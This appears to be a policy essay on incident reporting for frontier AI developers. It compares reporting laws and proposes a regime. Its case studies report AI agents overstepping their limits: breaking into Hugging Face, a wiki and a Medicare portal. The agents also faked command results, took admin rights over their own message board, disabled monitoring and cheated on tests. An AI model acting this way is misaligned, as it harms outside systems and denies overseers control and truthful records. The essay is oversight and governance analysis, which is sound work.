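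These are the hospitals' own explanations, and a hospital is unlikely to admit that it hid something. Blaming the illness is also convenient, because an outsider will struggle to disprove it. But sick patients do get worse for many reasons, so some of these answers are probably honest. The inspector general found that hospitals define harm differently, and HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* recommends a common classification, which would help honest staff and leave the others with fewer excuses.

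Hospitals reported even fewer events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that state or federal rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, and that they reported five. That rate of one in three is already low, and it leaves out events the hospitals missed. If the same share of those had been reportable, hospitals should have reported about 21 more events, and the rate falls to roughly 14%. This estimate is rough because the numbers are very small, but it shows how a regulator that checks reports only against the hospital's own list will overestimate the share of reportable events it receives.

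Medical records aren't fully independent evidence either. The staff who decide whether to report an event also write the notes, and a nurse who doesn't report a wrong dose may also leave it out of the notes. The inspector general's figures are therefore more likely to make hospitals look too good than too bad. Patient interviews would provide a third source, though patients often don't know what went wrong.

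### When more reports are good news

As with pilots' reports, a rising count may mean that more incidents happened or that a larger share of them were reported. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that 27% of Medicare patients were harmed in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. If each harmed patient counts as one event, hospitals that captured 14% of events would have recorded about 38 per 1,000 patients in 2008. Hospitals that captured 35% to 51% would have recorded between 88 and 128 per 1,000 in 2018. Someone who saw only the hospitals' own counts would think that care had become two or three times as dangerous, when it had probably become slightly safer.

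Similarly, in Gujarat, plants under the new rules had higher reported pollution than the others but lower actual pollution. A regulator that ranked plants by their audit reports would have punished the ones that had improved.

| Figure to watch | If reporting has improved | If incidents have increased |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per random inspection | Steady | Rising |
| Share of those incidents that companies had already reported | Rising | Steady |
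| Deaths and other harm that is hard to hide | Steady | Usually rising |
| Minor incidents reported for each serious one | Rising | Steady, if the work hasn't changed |

If reports and incidents both increase, every figure in the table may rise. The share already reported is the most useful figure because it measures reporting directly. But it requires random inspections every year, and a regulator that starts them only after the count has jumped will have no earlier figure to compare with. Death counts are easier to obtain, but most industries have too few deaths in a year to show a trend. The regulator should also divide each count by the amount of work done, since a company that doubles its output may have twice the incidents without becoming more dangerous.

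Regulators should be especially careful about what they say in the first year after a reform. If a minister treats the extra reports as a scandal, companies will learn to send fewer.

### Choosing and paying an outside investigator

Investigating a serious incident may take experts weeks of work inside the company, and someone has to choose those experts. Cruise chose and paid the law firm that reviewed its crash. OpenAI avoided part of this problem after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It let two researchers from METR, and one from Redwood Research on contract to METR, investigate the agents' behavior, and METR took no fee. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms unusually openly in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

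OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using improvised message boards since May and broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread, or how well the company had investigated it. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and talked to nine of its staff in some depth. They could ask for data but not fetch it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

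OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers state that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise, but readers cannot check this.

The analysis also depended on OpenAI. The transcripts of the agents' actions were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed that it sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. As a check, they could have had another developer's model, or an open model running on their own machines, repeat a random sample of the work.

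The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them everything. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of which they already had. They then took 100 random messages from the agents' main message board and looked for the author of each. They traced 93 to the exact action that sent the message and another six to an agent, but could not trace the remaining one.

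This is a good check, similar to comparing two lists of incidents. It has the same weakness, because both sets of data came from OpenAI, and agents that had communicated only by other means might appear in neither. The agents may also have interfered with the evidence, and an automatic record is much less useful if the agents it records can change it. More than 7% of the transcripts contained commands whose results the agents had faked, mostly as obvious small tests. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents also had administrator rights over the system that held it. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the board but couldn't rule it out.

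*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes in detail how about 700 agents had joined an attack on another company, and it states its own limits clearly. One reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong commented that nobody should call such a report independent in any sense, which goes too far. But the reader is right that OpenAI could refuse to let the researchers in next time, and even an investigator who works for free can want another invitation, just as an auditor in Gujarat wanted another contract. The researchers say they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls while they were drafting and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

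METR has since proposed that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access that includes running the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Better access would solve only part of the problem if the company still decides who gets it.

The company can pay for an investigation without choosing the investigator. Norwegian firms had to pay for their audits, but the agency decided whom to audit and how. For larger inquiries, companies in an industry could pay into a common fund, which would pay investigators a rate fixed in advance. The fund should also cover computing and data analysis, so that investigators don't need gifts from the company. A public body could keep a list of qualified investigators and draw one at random after each serious incident. Random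 selection also keeps the regulator from choosing, which matters because a regulator that approved a faulty plant might prefer a lenient investigator.

The investigator should decide which dates and questions the investigation covers, and be free to widen them if the evidence leads elsewhere. Some company secrets deserve protection, such as an unrepaired security flaw. The company could ask for cuts to the report, but someone else should decide on them, and the published version should include the number of cuts and the reasons for them.

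A random draw could pick someone who doesn't understand the technology or who works for a competitor. The company should be able to object on stated grounds, but another draw should choose the replacement. In a field with only a dozen qualified people, most will have worked for one of the companies or hope to. Re-checking can help, as it did in Gujarat. If a second team repeats part of every fifth investigation, and the first team doesn't know in advance which part, a lenient investigator risks being caught. This will be expensive, and in a small field the two teams will often know each other.

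## Applying the design to AI developers

An AI developer writes, stores and searches nearly all the evidence about its own incidents. The solvent plant's neighbours can smell a leak, and injured railway workers go to hospital, but the record of what an AI agent did in a test is on the developer's servers. Outsiders see only the traces the agent leaves on other people's machines. Hugging Face noticed such traces, and two researchers found the posts on the German wiki, but Services Australia missed the intrusion into the Medicare portal.

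All three incidents happened during OpenAI's own training and testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect more such incidents because developers use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards. For the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. A reporting rule that applied only to released products would miss incidents from the period when outsiders know least about a model.

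The logs are also too big for people to read. OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes, so software had to select what staff would look at, and a developer can honestly not know what its own files contain. Unlike a solvent tank, an AI system that failed may also have tampered with the evidence. During the Hugging Face incident, agents faked the results of some commands and gained administrator rights over the system that held their message board. Copies of the logs therefore need to go somewhere the models can't write to.

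### The laws in December 2026

Three US states have passed reporting laws for frontier AI developers, but only California's is in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois followed on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

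The table draws on California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The last column covers the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily. The information on Illinois's penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
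|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Same definition | Same definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm |
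| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same | Same | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's role, the response and the root cause, in stages |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
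| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

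California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The law doesn't define that word, so Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* advises companies to define it themselves. New York allows 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred "or" from reasonably believing that one did, so a developer that investigates slowly could argue that the later date counts. Illinois has removed that ambiguity by counting only from reasonable belief.

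None of the three requires a developer to correct its report. A company that learns more "may" file an amended version, so one in Cruise's position could leave the dragging out of its first report and never add it. The states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but that ban might not cover a slanted account of a smaller incident.

Reports kept confidential from the public can still reach prosecutors. California's emergency office can pass a report to other state agencies, and Illinois developers must send theirs directly to the attorney general, the only official who can seek a penalty. Legislators may see less than prosecutors. CalMatters (2025) reported that copies shared with California's legislature and governor may leave out anything that companies call a trade secret.

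California's penalties are too small to persuade a developer with much to lose to report. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed a $10 million penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but late amendments cut that to $1 million. Even if the state waived the whole penalty for developers that report, a developer in the earlier model would gain by reporting only if its other losses, L, were below pS/(1 − p). With a $1 million penalty (S) and an even chance of discovery (p), L must be under $1 million. With a 90% chance, it must be under $9 million. The penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and one cancelled contract could cost such a company more than $9 million. Smaller frontier developers have to report too, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

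### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Arnold and Llerena, writing within days of OpenAI's first notice, doubted that the state laws required any report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. None of these three applies, because the breach hurt nobody physically and did nothing like catastrophic damage. Even the theft of the weights of the world's most capable model would not be a reportable incident if nobody got hurt.

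The fourth kind doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the incident passes two further tests.

In July, it was unclear whether the agents had been deceptive. They had bypassed their restrictions and stolen the answers to a test, which looks deceptive, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means of finishing the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked command results, which METR and Redwood Research described in August, make deception somewhat easier to prove. But most of the fakes were obvious small tests, so a prosecutor would still have to connect them with an attempt to evade control.

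The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. OpenAI's test was an evaluation of hacking, so a lawyer for the company could argue that agents told to break into systems did what the test was designed to elicit. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is still arguably met, because the test called for hacking inside a sealed environment and OpenAI doesn't seem to have planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading seems better, because the law is about a model deceiving its developer, and a hacking test isn't designed to measure that.

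The hardest element is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider the breach far short of the laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. However, the laws' definition of catastrophic risk also lists the ways a catastrophe might come about, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the breach involved both. Still, almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, so "materially" must exclude some increases.

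Two honest lawyers could disagree about each of the three elements, all of which must be met. If a court had an independent 60% chance of accepting each one, it would accept all three only about 22% of the time. A report is supposed to provide the information that would settle the disagreement.

A later case fits the fourth category better. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply, but the company could still dispute whether they were deceptive and whether they increased risk.

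California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November under public nuisance and unfair competition law (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office alleges at least 80 cyber incidents, and he complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state is singling it out over a problem every major developer has found. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, even an official with subpoena powers can struggle to get evidence that only the developer holds.

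### The case for narrow triggers

Models often misbehave in testing. METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a duty to report each attempt would overwhelm a state office with reports of the same behavior. A broad reporting duty can also penalize the developers that monitor their models most carefully, because they find more incidents. Reports of unfixed security flaws would make the office that stores them a target for hackers.

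Lawmakers also have to define reportable events in a field that changes every few months. A list written in 2024 might not have included AI agents leaving one another messages on a wiki. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Politics also shapes the rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that followed the governor's 2024 veto of a tougher bill.

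The New York State Senate first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act, which covered any listed event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One listed event was a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version adopted California's definition instead. Developers now need only one legal analysis for three states, but it is as uncertain as the one above.

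These are good reasons to limit the number of urgent reports, but they don't justify waiting until somebody is hurt. The state forms require four short items, and Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty this light can cover many more events. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency adjust the list by regulation, which largely addresses the concern about outdated definitions.

### Proposals for change

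In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agencies' recommendations came out in November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the recommendations would widen the duty to report, cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

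California would also license outside auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. A METR employee told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers to get more work. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 and forbids basing an auditor's pay on the result, but the developer still picks the auditor. Under California's plan, auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The plan isn't binding until the legislature acts.

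Arnold and Llerena disagree with California about how quickly incidents should be reported. They think reports on many incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, could come later so that staff can concentrate on containing the damage. Where a quick report would interfere with that work, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. Delaying the details seems right, but the Medicare case shows why the simple notice shouldn't be delayed.

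They would also have reports include information that the state forms don't require, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the task gave the model, how the model differed from the public version and whether staff had seen anything similar before. These details would help a reader tell a worrying new ability from a poorly secured test environment. A regulator would need powers to investigate to get them, but SB 53 gives its emergency office only a duty to review the reports it receives.

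*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. Companies would design their own safety practices, and governments would check the companies' claims about them. The report calls for government to receive enough information on serious incidents, and treats sorting that information by urgency as one of the choices California must make early. The later moves of people who worked on the report illustrate how few experts there are to do the checking. After finishing that work, one contributor joined Anthropic, another joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser joined OpenAI.

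Wei and Heim offer a framework for designing such a system rather than a draft law. It has seven parts: the policy goal, who reports and who receives the reports, the type of incident, how far the risk must have materialised, enforcement, anonymity, and what happens after a report. California's recommendations deal mostly with the type of incident and enforcement. Harsher penalties are unlikely to produce frank accounts of near misses unless the state also decides how it may use those accounts.

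OpenAI says it wants "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry". It has an obvious interest in binding its competitors, but the case for industry-wide standards is sound, because a developer that discloses alone takes all the criticism. California's complaint cites the company's own October disclosure about disabled monitoring, and a competitor that published nothing would have given the state less to cite.

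Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and Singapore has called for more transparency about AI incidents.

The European Commission already has powers over AI developers, but it is not yet clear how it will use them. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, Europe has the largest fines but can't apply them to the incidents described here.

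### A worked regime

The regime in the table combines the designs that worked best in other industries and adapts them for cases where the reporter controls the evidence. No government has proposed it in this form.

| Part | Rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agent uses a network, account, machine or channel outside its written permissions; a model disables or falsifies monitoring; someone copies model weights without authority; or an employee writes that an event may have increased the risk | US nuclear plants' list of observable events |
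| First notice | Within 24 hours of a person reviewing a flag and not dismissing it. An unreviewed flag starts the clock after seven days. The notice goes to the regulator's duty officer and to anyone whose systems the model touched | NIS2's early warning |
| Full report | 30 days after the first notice, then monthly until the incident is over | NIS2 |
| Records | Logs, permissions and dismissed flags go at once to storage that neither the models nor the project's staff can alter, and stay there for three years | China's automatic air monitors |
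| Protections | No penalty for honest mistakes in a prompt notice. The state can't use the notice or staff interviews to prove a violation, but it can use the logs | US military safety investigations |
| Checks | A quarterly return, even if there is nothing to report. Investigators drawn at random and paid from a common fund examine the worst cases and a sample of dismissed flags | Gujarat's auditors |
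| Penalties | A charge for each day of delay, a separate penalty for failing to monitor, and up to 3% of worldwide revenue for concealment | The EU AI Act |

The trigger depends on whether an agent exceeded its written permissions, not on harm, deception or catastrophe. Two people reading the same log would usually agree on whether it did. A model that cheats on a test using only permitted tools doesn't trigger a report, which excludes much of the routine misbehaviour. If the same fault recurs, the developer can add it to the existing report, as nuclear plants can with related failures.

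The first notice needs only the facts already suggested for the people affected, plus whether the activity has stopped and what the developer doesn't yet know. The full report would use the form described earlier, with Arnold and Llerena's questions added, and the developer would have a duty to correct it within a day.

The protection would cover what a developer says in its notice, but not the conduct it reports. A company whose AI agents broke into a hospital's computer systems would still owe the hospital damages, and a prosecutor could still build a case from the logs. But a frank notice wouldn't make that case any easier to build than a vague one would. Protection from dismissal would extend to all staff and contractors, including anyone who speaks to an investigator.

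### Testing the regime on three incidents

The next table assumes that the regime and SB 53 both applied to OpenAI throughout 2026.

| Incident | What OpenAI did | Under SB 53 | Under the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Told the company on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Arguably nothing; otherwise a short statement by 4 August | A notice in late May about agents reaching the internet, and an update by 28 June. Hugging Face told by 20 July; full report by 19 August |
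| German wiki | Confirmed it on 5 September, after Reuters' story | Almost certainly nothing | A notice to the regulator and the site's owner by 22 June, if the visitor from OpenAI recognised the posts |
| Medicare portal | Emailed the agency on 10 September | Almost certainly nothing | A notice by 13 August, or by 27 June if monitoring had flagged the intrusion when it happened |

The regime would have made little difference to Hugging Face after the attack, when OpenAI moved quickly anyway, but it would have helped earlier. A regulator would have known for about six weeks that agents were getting out, and would have heard about the message board 13 days before the break-in. It might have asked OpenAI to stop the tests, or filed the notices and done nothing. Either way, the people deciding on 7 July whether to resume testing would have found the earlier sightings in their own company's reports.

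The wiki result depends on whether the visitor on 21 June understood the pages, because otherwise the clock never started. The seven-day rule would help only if OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the agents' traffic to the site.

In the Medicare case, notice by 13 August would have reached the agency 28 days before the email did. Better monitoring would have helped more, because an automatic flag on 19 June, even if nobody read it, would have started the clock on 26 June and made notice due the next day, 75 days before the email. SB 53 would not have helped Services Australia even if the intrusion had counted as a critical safety incident, because the report would have gone to California authorities. California's proposed 48-hour limit has the same weakness unless the law also requires notice to the people affected.

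The test is biased in the regime's favor because its rules are based partly on knowledge of how these incidents went wrong. A harder test would be an incident in which an agent did damage while staying within its permissions. For example, an agent authorized to send email could defraud someone without accessing any forbidden machine. Only the clause about employees' written concerns would cover that, and someone would have to notice the fraud first.

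### Costs and ways round the rules

A developer with 80 incidents a year, the number California alleges for OpenAI, and three false alarms for each one would send the regulator 320 first notices a year, fewer than one a day. At 15 minutes each, the 240 false alarms would take the regulator 60 hours. If each full report took 40 hours to write, the developer would need about two full-time staff to write them. Storing 50 petabytes of logs at an assumed $5 per terabyte a month would cost $3 million a year. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing on one case, so five such cases a year would cost $2 million, excluding staff pay. A large developer can afford this, but a small one with a single frontier model might not be able to, so the common fund should charge companies according to their revenue.

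Fast reporting takes time from the engineers who understand an incident when they are needed to stop it, and this burden is harder to put in dollars.

A developer could avoid most reports by writing generous permissions. If every agent may use the whole internet, for example, no internet use would exceed an agent's limits. The regulator should therefore see the permissions before a test starts, and the developer should have to give a reason for any that are unusually broad. Staff could also dismiss flags too readily, so investigators re-check a sample. Managers could also make the monitoring less sensitive so that it raises fewer flags.

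Companies might also move risky tests. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and all three state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer could run its hacking tests abroad or build agents from several smaller models. Applying the rule to a developer wherever it runs its tests would address the first problem. To address the second, the rule could cover any system, whatever its size, that a frontier developer tests for dangerous abilities, although that would give the developer a reason not to test.

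Weak monitoring is the hardest of these for outsiders to detect. An independent tester could measure it by planting harmless violations, such as an agent that contacts a forbidden server and does nothing else. If the tester plants 20 and the developer reports 12, the developer's completeness rate for that kind of incident is about 60%. The rate for real incidents may be lower, because a capable agent that is trying to hide will be harder to catch than a test agent designed to be detectable.
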